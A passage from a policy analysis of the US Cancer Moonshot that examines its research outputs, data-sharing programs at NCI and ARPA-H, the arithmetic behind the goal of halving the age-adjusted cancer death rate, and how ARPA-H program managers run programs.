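Rathmell's review in December 2024 mainly counted outputs. From 2017 to 2023, Moonshot funding produced more than 3,400 publications, 89 clinical trials and 78 patent filings. About 30 percent of the lead scientists outside NCI were new investigators. These figures show that the money supported a lot of research, but not whether the work went faster, because they aren't compared with figures for similar grants. Rathmell acknowledged that an increase in data sharing among Moonshot scientists might likewise reflect wider changes in research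 policy.

Some patients may already have benefited. Rathmell cited an experimental immunotherapy that shrank brain tumors in children and restored lost abilities in several patients. In a trial of a drug combination called ViPOR, some people whose cancer had stopped responding to standard treatment were alive more than four years later. One of the investigators said many of them would otherwise have died within a year. These results are encouraging, but they come from individual trials and are weak evidence about the pace of cancer research as a whole.

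Outside assessments are few and brief. *Cancer Moonshot 2.0*, a commentary connected to a Lancet Oncology commission on US cancer research, credits NCI with starting programs on many of the panel's priorities but concludes that "numerous challenges" kept the Moonshot from reaching its full potential. The commission aimed to build on the panel's recommendations, so this criticism comes from people who broadly supported the plan. Biden said in 2017 that the effort had a running start but was "nowhere near finishing the race" (Healio, 2017).

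The goal helped attract attention and perhaps money, as talk of a cure had in 1971. It was more cautious than that earlier promise because it offered only faster progress. But nobody defined the goal well enough to determine whether the country met it.

### Was an expert panel the right way to choose?

One objection to expert panels is that they produce a list everyone can accept. The Blue Ribbon Panel fits this description in that it approved every proposal from its working groups, covered most parts of cancer research, and drew heavily on projects scientists already wanted. If peer review favors safe ideas because committee members have to agree, a larger committee of leading scientists is unlikely to correct the problem. But without a study of the ideas the groups turned down, no one can tell whether they missed better ones.

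Panel members also had an interest in the outcome. Jacks and Jaffee came from universities that compete for NCI money, and other members could expect their own fields to gain. The Moonshot panel recommended topics but did not choose who received the money, so the conflict was milder than in the virus program of the 1970s, where contractors helped judge contracts.

In the panel's defense, broad agreement was valuable in 2016. Many scientists had opposed the 1971 Act, but this time scientists wrote the research plan, and their advisory board accepted it with no votes against. Having a plan ready before the money arrived probably helped NCI commit so much of it in the first year. It may also have helped persuade Congress, though the timing alone can't prove that.

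On balance, the panel was a good way to spend a modest sum quickly on research that was ready to expand. It was poorly suited to making large, risky investments or stopping weak projects, because it was advisory and could not fund or end a project itself. Paskett's request for numbers was practical. The panel could have made success easier to measure by attaching a starting figure and a target to at least some of its recommendations before NCI spent any money.

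## Shared data and partnerships between companies

The Blue Ribbon Panel wanted a national system in which researchers, doctors and patients could pool and analyze cancer data. Critics of the 1971 approach had objected to the way NCI's virus program concentrated money in a small circle of laboratories. Open data was not one of their main demands, but it at least lets outsiders use what those laboratories find.

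### Why cancer data stays scattered

Hospitals record most information about cancer patients to treat them, and each keeps its own files. For rare cancers, no single hospital sees enough patients to learn much. Childhood cancers make up only 1 to 3 percent of US cancer diagnoses, and the data on them sits in separate hospitals, research institutions and registries, according to *Embracing AI to Combat Childhood Cancer*, a Department of Health and Human Services plan for 2026 and 2027. ARPA-H noted in January 2026 that parents often carry binders and CDs from one specialist to the next.

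Privacy is one obstacle to sharing data. *Behind the Scenes of the Human Breast Cell Atlas Project* explains that sequencing data can increasingly identify a person and even their relatives, so removing a name doesn't make a record anonymous. Patients may also have consented to one study but not to others.

Incompatible formats also make data hard to share. One hospital may store a diagnosis as a code and another in a typed note or a PDF. Research formats vary too, because laboratories use different instruments and software. Gibbs, Pozhidayeva and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysis of clinical, single cell, and spatial data* that the volume and variety of data make it hard to combine results even within a single research network with common standards.

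Scientists also have reasons to delay sharing data, because they build careers on publications and a rival may use data released early to publish first. The Human Tumor Atlas Network, a Moonshot project, aims to release data as soon as its centers produce it. But most centers hold their data until they are about to submit a paper, partly because journals require its release at that point and partly because the centers want to check its quality.

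Finally, data can be worth money. Companies that train diagnostic software need large collections of scans, and a drug company may not want rivals to learn from its trials. Combining data is expensive, and everyone who uses the combined data benefits. A company that paid for the work would be helping its competitors, and a laboratory that paid would have less for its own experiments. This is a good argument for public funding, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much the combined data would speed up research.

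### NCI's data commons

NCI began planning its first large shared resource, the Genomic Data Commons, in 2014 and opened it in June 2016, three months before the panel delivered its report, so the first Moonshot extended work already under way. Before the commons opened, The Cancer Letter described it as a $20 million project. It began with more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data from two earlier programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Cancer Institute Unveils Genomic, Clinical Data Platform*. The larger program, The Cancer Genome Atlas, had analyzed more than 11,000 tumors of 33 types.

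The commons' staff run the genetic data from every project through the same software, so differences between two sets of tumors are less likely to come from how two laboratories processed them. A researcher can then select a group of patients online and check, for instance, whether those with a mutation in a certain gene survived longer. By June 2026 the commons held more than 10 petabytes of data from 91 projects, according to Cancer Research Data Commons' *The Genomic Data Commons at the Ten-Year Mark* (2026). A childhood cancer dataset that the commons released in October 2025 became its second most used within a few months.

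The Genomic Data Commons is now one of seven collections in the Cancer Research Data Commons. The others cover proteins, medical images, clinical studies, population research, trials in dogs with cancer, and data that fits nowhere else. Together the seven hold more than 17 petabytes from 533 studies and over 200,000 people, according to Cancer Research Data Commons' *Connecting Data to Accelerate Cancer Research*. The imaging collection had 71,082 cases in June 2025 (Cancer Research Data Commons' *CRDC Components* (2025)).

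### The tumor atlases

NCI launched the Human Tumor Atlas Network in 2018 to carry out the panel's proposal for mapping tumors as they develop. Each center studies a particular change, such as a colon growth becoming cancerous, and builds a three-dimensional map of the cells involved. The centers choose their own methods to suit their research, but this makes the results hard to compare. By January 2026 the network had used 31 types of measurement on 10,585 samples from 2,372 cases, according to its data portal.

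A coordinating center run by four institutions tries to make these results compatible. Working groups draft a standard for each type of data and invite comments. Scientists from the atlas centers made 871 comments on 18 drafts. The coordinating center then checks each submission against the standards and removes details such as dates in image files that could reveal a patient's birthday. Anyone can download the processed data after registering for free, but researchers who want the raw genetic data need NIH's approval. NIH had approved 113 projects by September 2024.

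Researchers can use shared data to study only the people it includes. In September 2024, 69 percent of the network's participants were white and 2 percent were Hispanic, although the panel had wanted its work to reach all populations. When NCI asked its scientific advisers to approve a second phase in 2023, it promised to prioritize projects with more diverse patients.

### The Moonshot's rule on open data

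NCI also required applicants for Moonshot grants to submit a plan for making their papers, and as far as possible the data behind them, public immediately on publication, or to explain why they could not. NIH's general policy at the time allowed a delay of up to a year before papers became public.

The rule addressed the problem of credit by letting scientists publish before they shared their data. But this also means that data from an experiment that never leads to a paper can stay private, and other laboratories may then repeat work that has already failed. The Moonshot's rule came before a wider change at NIH, which since 2023 has required data-sharing plans for most of the research it funds.

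### The Partnership for Accelerating Cancer Therapies

Doctors need biomarkers, measurable signs in the blood or tumor, to predict which patients will benefit from immunotherapy. Every company that develops immunotherapy drugs needs reliable ways to measure biomarkers, but the companies compete mainly over the drugs. That makes biomarkers a suitable subject for a precompetitive partnership, in which rivals work together on tools or data that none of them expects to own.

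NIH and 11 drug companies launched the Partnership for Accelerating Cancer Therapies (PACT) in October 2017 with a five-year budget of $215 million. The members included Bristol-Myers Squibb, Genentech, Novartis and Pfizer. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that Congress created to raise private money for NIH's work, manages the partnership, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises it. NIH pledged up to $160 million, and each company promised $1 million a year. A twelfth company later joined and the total rose to $220 million, according to FNIH's *Our mission is to maximize the benefits of immune therapies*.

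PACT relied on laboratories at Dana-Farber, Stanford, MD Anderson and Mount Sinai, and on a shared database at Dana-Farber. NCI awarded the four institutions $53.6 million for this work, Clinical OMICs reported. The laboratories first had to agree on how to take measurements, so they tested identical samples and compared their results for tumor DNA and RNA sequencing, counts of different immune cells in blood, and staining of several proteins in a slice of tumor. They could then analyze samples from many early trials in the same way, which allows researchers to compare the trials.

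PACT produced common methods, a network of laboratories and a database that other researchers can use. Its larger purpose was to find biomarkers that improve treatment. FNIH's summary lists no biomarker that doctors now use because of the partnership, though a new test can take many years to move from trials to routine care.

A million dollars a year is a small sum for a large drug company, and taxpayers covered most of the rest. PACT is good evidence that rivals will cooperate on measurement when joining is cheap and a neutral body runs the project. It gives little reason to think they would have paid for the work themselves or would share anything closer to their products.

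### ARPA-H's data projects

ARPA-H has taken on the same problem with time-limited programs that are meant to hand their results to other organizations. Its Biomedical Data Fabric program pays nearly 20 teams to build tools for finding, converting and combining health data. At the start, ARPA-H named NCI and two other NIH institutes to take over the tools.

One of the tools uses a language model to convert data into a standard format. In a demonstration, it cut conversion time by 90 percent and recovered 15 percent more usable data, according to Cancer Research Data Commons' *CRDC at the AACR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). NCI is now evaluating it for the portal through which scientists submit data. If the results hold up in everyday use, the tool would remove much of the tedious work that discourages scientists from sharing data.

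The program also led to ARPA-H's most ambitious data project, Pediatric Care eXpansion (PCX). In a pilot, researchers connected cancer records from two large hospitals and converted more than 90 percent of the clinical notes, electronic records and genetic data into a common format. In January 2026 ARPA-H announced $50 million to extend the exchange to more than 200 hospitals and care centers, starting with children's brain cancer. Erika Kim, who had worked on NCI's tumor atlases, manages PCX.

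PCX differs from NCI's commons in purpose as well as size. NCI built its collections for research, whereas ARPA-H wants doctors to use PCX while treating a child. A specialist could see a patient's scans, laboratory results and past treatments in one place and compare them with those of similar patients. ARPA-H says this should shorten the time between a question and a decision from months to weeks. That goal is more useful than the first Moonshot's "decade's worth of progress" because it is measurable.

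Going from two hospitals to 200 is a large step, however. The budget averages about $250,000 per site, and the small rural centers that ARPA-H wants to include are likely to have fewer technical staff than the pilot hospitals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others have pledged help such as computing credits and engineers. In February 2026 ARPA-H was still asking families and doctors how to select and test the funded projects, according to its *Pediatric Care eXpansion (PCX)*.

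PCX is also less new than ARPA-H claims in its 2027 budget request, *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, which calls it the first pediatric data network. The Children's Brain Tumor Network, which now takes part in PCX, released data on nearly 3,000 specimens in 2018, according to *The children's brain tumor network (CBTN)*. ARPA-H's contribution is its attempt to connect such networks to ordinary hospital records.

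ARPA-H's newest data-sharing project, HARBOR, will be a platform for AI research on medical scans that never leave the hospitals that made them. Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Utah won up to $42 million in November 2026 to build it (Bruce, 2026, *Boston Children's, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI*). Deans (2026), in *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides*, reports that it should also help hospitals analyze their own collections. This design answers two of the objections to sharing, since hospitals keep control of private records and may benefit from taking part.

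Leaving data with the organizations that hold it avoids the work of assembling a central collection, but makes the data harder to use. NCI's Childhood Cancer Data Initiative, which began in 2019 and is separate from the Moonshot, already lets researchers search several organizations' data without moving it into one place. HHS concedes that access to the underlying files is "not currently seamless", because each organization applies its own rules.

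### Does sharing speed up discovery?

User counts are the most common evidence, but they are unreliable. At a 2026 meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research, an NCI official said the Cancer Research Data Commons had more than 100,000 users a month. The platform's home page lists the same number per year. The Genomic Data Commons, one of the platform's seven parts, recorded 233,000 visitors in March 2026, which is more than either figure.

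Part of the confusion is over what counts as a user. In *NCI Genomic Data Commons*, Staudt reported 73,000 users in January 2021 but explained that this was a count of internet addresses. One scientist may use several addresses, a whole laboratory may share one, and a program that copies web pages also has one. Yet NCI Frederick's *Genomic Data Commons 2.0* describes a later count of 90,000 a month as "researchers". The rise since 2021 probably reflects growing interest, but it does not show that cancer research has tripled.

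Publications are a better sign because they at least show that someone has used the data. NCI (2026) credits the tumor atlas network with about 200 papers and preprints and more than 50 new tools. The first breast cancer paper from The Cancer Genome Atlas, published in 2012, has more than 11,000 citations. But many of the atlas papers come from the scientists NCI paid to collect the data, and citation counts don't show whether later work depended on open access. The staff of the Genomic Data Commons call its true impact "immeasurable", which is high praise but also concedes that the impact can't be measured.

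A fairer test compares open data with similar data that is closed. In 2007, Heather Piwowar and colleagues made this comparison for 85 publications of cancer trials that had measured gene activity. Those with public data received about 69 percent more citations, after adjusting for the journal, the date and the authors' country. But better-funded or more confident teams may be more willing to share, so some of the difference could come from the quality of the work. In 2013, Piwowar and Todd Vision studied more than 10,000 papers, accounted for more such factors, and found a smaller advantage of about 9 percent.

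The economist Heidi Williams found stronger evidence in the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera sequenced some genes before the public project did and charged for access to them until the public project had sequenced them too, by 2003 at the latest. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, and the gap was still visible in 2009. Her evidence is persuasive because the restrictions were brief and depended largely on who sequenced a gene first.

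Williams's result supports the main idea behind the Moonshot's data policy, but it doesn't show how much NCI's commons have achieved. Celera's gene data were easy to use once they were free, whereas hospital records are messy, and much of the money spent on a data commons goes into cleaning them. Removing a restriction on good data may therefore bring a larger return than building a new collection from poor data.

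PCX can't connect 200 hospitals on the same day, so ARPA-H could choose the order by lottery and compare the hospitals that have joined with those still waiting. The time that a child with a brain tumor waits for a diagnosis or treatment plan would be a much better measure than the number of visitors to a website.

### Upkeep after the launch money

The Moonshot's launch budget ended in 2023, and a database loses value quickly if nobody maintains it. That year, NCI asked its advisers to approve $17 million a year for five more years of the tumor atlases, including $3 million a year for the coordinating center. The atlases' second phase began in the fall of 2024. The center's award for fiscal 2024 was $2.3 million, according to the federal grant record *Human Tumor Atlas Network* in NIH RePORTER.

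For the renewal, NCI wanted to limit competition for the coordinating center, and its advisers asked for a stronger justification. NCI replied that reusing the existing system would save money and avoid disruption. That was reasonable, since moving a large database to a new team is expensive and risky. But the operator of a shared resource becomes harder to replace each year, and almost automatic renewal was one of the faults that Zinder's committee found in the earlier virus program.

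Most of these resources are doing well in 2026. NCI was still adding data and features to its commons in September. Sharing of childhood cancer data is growing more slowly than officials suggest. HHS wants the childhood initiative to share 30,000 cases by October 2027, up from 23,802 in October 2025. In the first half of fiscal 2026, a quarter of the time available, the initiative added 819 cases, about 13 percent of the required increase, yet HHS described the goal as on track.

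ARPA-H's projects will be harder to sustain because the agency doesn't intend to run them permanently. NCI plans to adopt some of the Biomedical Data Fabric tools by the end of 2026 and is arranging a contract to buy software for this purpose. ARPA-H named no long-term funder for PCX in its January announcement. Hospitals might pay to stay connected if the network saves their doctors time. If it mainly helps researchers elsewhere, hospitals will have little incentive to pay, and the same lack of incentive kept the data scattered before.

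## Whether halving the cancer death rate was an ambitious goal

Biden relaunched the Moonshot on February 2, 2022, when the first campaign's initial funding had less than two years left. The first campaign had aimed to make ten years' progress in five. Biden replaced that aim with two national goals for the next 25 years. One was to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least 50 percent", in the words of the White House. The other was to improve the experience of patients and their families, and it had no numerical target.

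### More coordination, little money

The second Moonshot relied on coordination across the government. Danielle Carnival led it from the White House, and the Cancer Cabinet brought together at least 18 departments, agencies and offices. NCI remained responsible for research, but it does not control many of the ways to prevent cancer deaths. Officials explained in The Cancer Letter's *Biden reignites Cancer Moonshot, convenes "Cancer Cabinet" to increase screening* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) promotes vaccines, and that the agency that runs Medicare can help patients with the costs of joining a clinical trial.

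The White House also urged Americans to catch up on more than 9.5 million cancer screenings missed during the pandemic, and asked NCI to study blood tests that look for many cancers at once. NCI's director, Ned Sharpless, warned his advisory board that these tests might not work and could lead doctors to treat harmless growths. NCI had already dropped "early" from the tests' name because nobody had proved that they detect cancer early.

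The relaunch included no request for more funding, according to Michigan Public's *Here's how the Biden administration says it will halve cancer death rates* (2022). Medical Xpress' *Biden relaunches cancer 'moonshot' to halve death rate* (2022) reported that only $400 million of the 2016 money remained for 2022 and 2023. Cancer organizations welcomed the goal and immediately asked for money to pursue it. Jed Manocherian, who chairs the advocacy group ACT for NIH, complained that NCI could fund only one in eight worthwhile applications.

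Officials avoided promising a cure. One told reporters that the White House was choosing its words precisely "so that we can hold ourselves accountable". This wording was an improvement on 1971, when the public heard a promise that nobody could define.

### What the goal measures

Cancer is mostly a disease of old age, so an aging country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at every age stays the same. Age adjustment removes this effect. Statisticians calculate the death rate within each age group, multiply it by that group's share of a fixed standard population, and add up the results. The US standard is the population of 2000, which *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) divides into 20 age groups.

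Suppose that each year cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 900 of every 100,000 older people. If 12 percent of the population is over 65, the overall death rate is 152 per 100,000. If that share grows to 18 percent, the overall rate rises to 203, although the risk within each age group has not changed. The age-adjusted rate stays at 152 because it is still calculated with 12 percent of the population over 65.

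Sharpless, like Bailar before him, preferred the cancer death rate to survival after diagnosis because earlier detection doesn't distort it. The second Moonshot adopted this measure, which answered the complaint that the 1971 approach had no agreed measure of success.

In The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal to halve cancer death*, Sharpless put the latest cancer death rate at 146 per 100,000 and the target at 73. The baseline was the 2019 rate because national death statistics take time to compile.

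### The arithmetic of halving

If the rate falls by the same proportion *r* every year, the share left after 25 years is (1 − *r*)^25. The table applies this formula to a starting rate of 146.

| Annual decline | Total fall after 25 years | Rate after 25 years | Years needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 30% | 103 | 49 |
| 2.3% | 44% | 82 | 30 |
| 2.73% | 50% | 73 | 25 |

Small differences in how fast the death rate falls each year add up. With a decline of 2.3 percent a year, the country would reach the goal about five years late, while at 1.4 percent it would need nearly twice the time allowed.

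The White House justified its optimism by noting that the cancer death rate had fallen about 25 percent in the first 20 years of the century. That is an average of 1.4 percent a year, and the goal required almost double that pace. However, the decline had recently accelerated.

### What NCI's researchers projected

Shiels, Lipkowitz and colleagues (2023) at NCI soon examined whether the goal was realistic. *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal* estimated trends from 2000 to 2019 for all cancers combined and for the six that kill the most Americans. Those six caused 57 percent of cancer deaths in 2019. The data on deaths came from CDC's death certificate data, and the data on new diagnoses and survival came from cancer registries.

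The researchers assumed that the cancer death rate would keep falling from 2022 to 2047 at its 2016 to 2019 pace of 2.3 percent a year. It would then fall by 44 percent in total, short of the goal. They calculated that halving the rate would require a decline of 2.7 percent a year.

The table below gives the recent trend for each cancer, with figures from the National Cancer Institute's *NCI study outlines opportunities to achieve President Biden's Cancer Moonshot goal*. The last column applies the formula above to each trend.

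| Cancer | Period | Change in death rate per year | Change if continued for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 2014–2019 | −4.7% | −70% |
| Colorectal | 2010–2019 | −2.0% | −40% |
| Breast | 2013–2019 | −1.2% | −26% |
| Prostate | 2013–2019 | −0.6% | −14% |
| Liver | 2016–2019 | −0.5% | −12% |
| Pancreatic | 2006–2019 | +0.2% | +5% |
| All others | 2016–2019 | −1.7% | −35% |
| All cancers | 2016–2019 | −2.3% | −44% |

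Only the death rate from lung cancer was on course to halve. The death rate from prostate cancer had been falling by 3.4 percent a year before 2013, but was now falling much more slowly. Deaths from liver cancer had just begun to fall after rising for decades.

Some summaries of the study give the wrong overall trend. The Institute of Cancer Research's *New study reveals key priorities to guide US President Biden's Cancer Moonshot* (2023) puts it at 1.7 percent a year, the figure for cancers outside the leading six. At that pace the total fall would be 35 percent, but the summary correctly reports 44 percent.

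To close the gap, Shiels and her colleagues mainly recommended wider use of methods that already work. They wanted less smoking, more colonoscopies, more hormone therapy to prevent and treat breast cancer, and more detection and treatment of hepatitis B and C, which can lead to liver cancer. They also made recommendations on obesity and alcohol. For pancreatic cancer, where existing methods do little, they called for better early detection and for drugs against KRAS, the gene that drives most of these tumors.

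Many of these methods reach some groups of Americans much less than others. Monica Bertagnolli, who had succeeded Sharpless at NCI, said that halving the death rate would be "impossible without addressing cancer health equity". Mack Roach had made a similar argument about the first Moonshot.

The study gives good reasons for choosing these measures, but its published summaries don't show how much each would add to the annual decline. Separate modeling of screening suggests the gains may be modest. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* projects that a rise of 10 percentage points in the use of recommended screening for lung, colorectal, breast and cervical cancer would prevent thousands of deaths over the lifetimes of the people involved. Cancer kills about 600,000 people in the United States each year.

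### Was the goal just the existing trend?

Sharpless told his advisory board in February 2022 that the goal was "very achievable", since the death rate had already fallen substantially since the 1990s. *From the Earth to the Moon (and Back)* (2022), a medical journal editorial, also judged it likely to succeed. The arithmetic partly supported them, since the existing decline of 2.3 percent a year would take the country most of the way. The choice of 2019 as the baseline also made the goal easier. Halving the rate from 146 in 2019 to 73 in 2047 allows 28 years and requires a decline of only about 2.4 percent a year, so by this measure the White House had promised little more than the existing trend.

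But the fast trend covered only four years, and much of it came from one disease. Lung cancer was expected to cause about 130,000 of the 609,360 cancer deaths in 2022, according to American Cancer Society estimates in The Washington Times (2022). Its death rate was falling 4.7 percent a year, and it caused about a fifth of cancer deaths, so it accounted for about one percentage point of the overall decline of 2.3 percent a year.

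Lung cancer contributes less to the overall decline as it becomes rarer. Suppose its death rate keeps falling at 4.7 percent a year and the rate for all other cancers falls at about 1.7 percent, for an initial overall decline of 2.3 percent a year. After 25 years, the overall rate would be down 42 percent, slightly less than the 44 percent that a constant 2.3 percent decline would produce. To keep the overall decline at 2.3 percent, let alone reach 2.7, the death rate for other cancers would have to fall faster each year.

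The decline in lung cancer deaths may slow. Smoking fell from 42 percent of American adults in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023, and a drop of that size cannot happen again. Siegel and colleagues still attribute about 183,000, or 29 percent, of the cancer deaths expected in 2026 to smoking, so large gains remain possible. Former smokers also keep a raised risk for years, so the benefits of past quitting arrive slowly. *Estimated Projection of US Cancer Incidence and Death to 2040* projects that less smoking and more screening will keep lowering the lung cancer death rate in the coming decades. The benefits of reduced smoking will thus fade gradually, while obesity tends to raise cancer deaths. Cancers associated with obesity, including those of the breast, uterus, pancreas and liver, have become more common, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation*.

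In 2023 Shiels was more cautious than Sharpless had been, saying that wider use of proven tools "might" make the "ambitious goal" achievable. Her view fits the evidence better. Sharpless was right that the target was close to the recent trend, but the trend was harder to maintain than he implied.

### The figures since 2022

The decline in the cancer death rate has slowed. From 2015 to 2019, the rate fell by 2.3 percent a year in men and 1.9 percent in women, according to the annual report that NCI publishes with CDC and two cancer organizations (American Hospital Association, *Report overall cancer deaths decline 2015 2019*, 2022). From 2018 to 2022, it fell by 1.7 percent a year in men and 1.3 percent in women (American Hospital Association, *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*).

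*Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest official rate, 139.4 per 100,000 in 2024, down 1.7 percent from 141.8 in 2023. If the rate had kept falling at 2.3 percent a year after 2019, it would have been about 130 in 2024, and about 42,000 fewer people would have died of cancer that year. It actually fell 4.5 percent over those five years, or 0.9 percent a year. Statisticians changed their population estimates during this period, so the comparison is approximate, but the shortfall is still substantial.

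Missed screenings during the pandemic explain little of this. Models that NCI helped run in 2020 predicted about 10,000 extra deaths from breast and colorectal cancer by 2030, or roughly 1,000 a year.

To reach 73 by 2047, the cancer death rate would have to fall by 2.8 percent every year from 2024. If it kept falling at the latest annual pace of 1.7 percent, it would reach 94, which is 36 percent below the 2019 baseline. At the average pace since 2019, it would reach only 113, or 23 percent below the baseline. The country is therefore not on course to halve the rate, although it has more than 20 years left and a few major new treatments could change the trend.

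Provisional figures for 2025 are inconclusive. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 622,832 cancer deaths, 0.5 percent more than in 2024, but gives no age-adjusted rate for cancer. If aging and population growth raised the number of deaths as much as in an average year from 2019 to 2024, the rate fell by about 1 percent.

The official 2025 rate will probably look better than that, partly because the Census Bureau changed its method again and its new estimates include many more very old people. Deaths from all causes among Americans aged 85 and over rose by 1 percent in 2025, yet the death rate in that group fell by almost 8 percent. That would mean the group grew by about 9 percent in a year, which is far too fast to be real. Because cancer deaths are concentrated among older people, a larger estimate of their numbers lowers the cancer death rate even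 if no one lives longer. Anyone checking progress toward the goal will need to recalculate earlier years with the same population estimates.

### A lower rate can mean more deaths

The goal was to halve the death rate, but it is easily read as a promise to halve the number of deaths. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* describes it that way, and The Washington Times reported that Biden hoped to save about 300,000 lives a year, roughly half the annual total.

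In 2024 the cancer death rate fell by 1.7 percent, but the number of cancer deaths rose from 613,352 to 619,876 because the population was older and larger. Siegel and colleagues project 626,140 deaths for 2026. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) had predicted that rates would fall between 2007 and 2020 while deaths among men rose by 15 percent.

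If aging and population growth alone would raise the number of cancer deaths by half over 25 years, halving the age-adjusted death rate in that time would reduce the number by only a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). That assumption is realistic. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of cancer deaths rose by about 3 percent while the rate fell by 4.5 percent, so aging and growth added about 8 percent in five years. The same pace for 25 years would add 48 percent.

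In that case 600,000 deaths a year would become 900,000 without any reduction in risk, and 450,000 with the rate halved. The country would have 150,000 fewer deaths a year than in 2019 and 450,000 fewer than it would otherwise have had, and neither figure matches Biden's 300,000. The second is the better measure of what the effort achieved, while hospitals could use the first to estimate how many dying patients to expect.

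The White House was right to choose the age-adjusted death rate, because no health program can stop people from growing old. But even if that rate falls, hospitals may have more patients to treat, and people who see more cancer around them may find it hard to believe in progress.

### Who could take credit for success?

Even if the cancer death rate halves by 2047, the second Moonshot may have had little to do with it. The US rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by 34 percent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics report 2026*, which attributes the decline mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Cigarette taxes, public health campaigns, drug companies and decades of research all contributed, most of them long before the 2022 relaunch.

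The society estimates that the decline prevented 4.8 million deaths. To get this figure, its researchers apply the death rates of the peak years to each later year's population, then subtract the actual deaths. The estimate reflects every cause of the decline, so the full number can't be credited to any single program.

Rates also fell in other countries. *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries* compares eight rich countries from 2000 to 2020, before the second Moonshot, and the age-adjusted rate fell in all of them. The US rate fell the most, by 29 percent, followed by Czechia's at 28 percent, and Japan's fell the least, by 17 percent. American policy or medicine may partly explain why the US rate fell the most, but most of the decline would probably have happened without a US-specific program.

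The second Moonshot's measures have had too little time to affect deaths, so the slowdown since 2019 is not evidence that it failed, either. *The Biden Cancer Moonshot* (White House, January 2025), the administration's closing account, lists a proposed tobacco rule and a text-message service to help American Indians and Alaska Natives quit smoking. If these measures prevent cancers, most of the benefit will come long after Biden's term, and only if his successors keep them.

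A national target can be useful even if meeting it doesn't show who deserves credit. This one led NCI to calculate the shortfall within 15 months and identify where progress was weakest, neither of which was possible with the first Moonshot's goal. It was less useful for holding officials accountable, because the launch plan set no interim targets and no agency was responsible for a particular part of the decline.

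The White House could have fixed much of this by adding targets for steps that reduce deaths, such as the share of adults screened for colorectal cancer, the number of smokers who quit, and the share of people with hepatitis C who receive treatment. These figures can change within a single presidential term.

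## How a program-manager agency works

The second Moonshot had a numerical target, but no official had to deliver any part of it. An agency on the ARPA model makes a program manager responsible for each target. The Pentagon founded the first such agency, DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. By 2018, DARPA had roughly 100 program managers and spent about $3 billion a year on outside research (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, 2018).

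### The life of a program

Scientists and engineers apply to ARPA-H for a job by proposing a whole program, whereas scientists apply to NIH for money for a project. ARPA-H candidates also submit up to five shorter ideas, because each manager should launch a new program every 12 to 18 months, according to the agency's *Program Manager Application*. If the ideas look promising, a technical lead helps the candidate refine them for a pitch to the agency's staff and leaders. Because new managers bring new programs, a hiring freeze like the one ARPA-H adopted after a White House order in July 2025 also slows the start of new programs.

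Once hired, the manager tests the concept with researchers, companies and other agencies, then asks the director's office to approve it. ARPA-H's timetable is more demanding than that of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA. At ARPA-E, this stage can take up to 18 months of a three-year term, so managers typically create only one program.

ARPA-H then publishes a call for proposals that sets the goals and leaves the methods to the applicants. In January 2026 it launched ADVOCATE, a program to build an AI system that can answer heart patients' questions and provide personalized care at any hour, according to Research!America's *ARPA-H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (2026). Haider Warraich, a doctor, manages the program. Teams had until February 27 to send a short summary and until April 1 for a full proposal, according to the funding notice in NJIT's *ARPA-H*. After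 reading a summary, the agency tells the team whether a full proposal is worth the effort.

Federal reviewers compare the proposals, and awards usually follow within a year of a program's announcement. The program manager advises a contracting officer on which teams to choose and what to require of them. ARPA-H has no laboratories, so the chosen teams, called performers, do all the research. They may be start-ups, large companies, universities or hospitals.

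Each agreement includes milestones, and ARPA-H pays a team only as it reaches them. A program normally has two or three phases separated by go/no-go gates, where unsuccessful teams drop out. Between gates, the manager visits the teams and can change, extend or cancel their work. ARPA-E's managers have used similar powers more often to expand projects than to cut them, though projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

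ARPA-H's funding stops once a team has shown that its idea works. Somebody else must then pay for a clinical trial, seek regulatory approval or bring the product into use, so managers look for partners to do this while they are still designing the program. Many managers leave before their programs finish and hand them to successors, so the person who promised a result may be gone when it is due.

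### The Heilmeier questions

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, developed a set of questions for judging proposed programs. ARPA-H adapted them to health and added two, on access and misuse. The table lists all ten questions as they appear in ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), with answers for ADVOCATE. The answers on time and cost are ARPA-H's usual ranges. Those on risks, exams and misuse are illustrations, not the agency's own.

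| Question | Applied to ADVOCATE |
|---|---|
| 1. What are you trying to do? | Build an AI system that gives heart patients personalized care at any hour |
| 2. How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Patients depend on cardiologists, and some counties have none |
| 3. What is new, and why could it work now? | AI agents can carry out a series of tasks as well as answer questions |
| 4. Who cares? | More than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease |
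| 5. What are the risks? | The system may miss an emergency, or doctors may refuse to use it |
| 6. How long will it take? | Three to five years |
| 7. How much will it cost? | $50 million to $150 million |
| 8. What are the mid-term and final exams? | Mid-term: match cardiologists' advice on test cases. Final: FDA authorization |
| 9. How will everyone get access? | Patients far from a cardiologist can use it, but some may lack a good internet connection |
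| 10. How could people misperceive or misuse it? | Patients may trust it too much, or criminals may steal their records |

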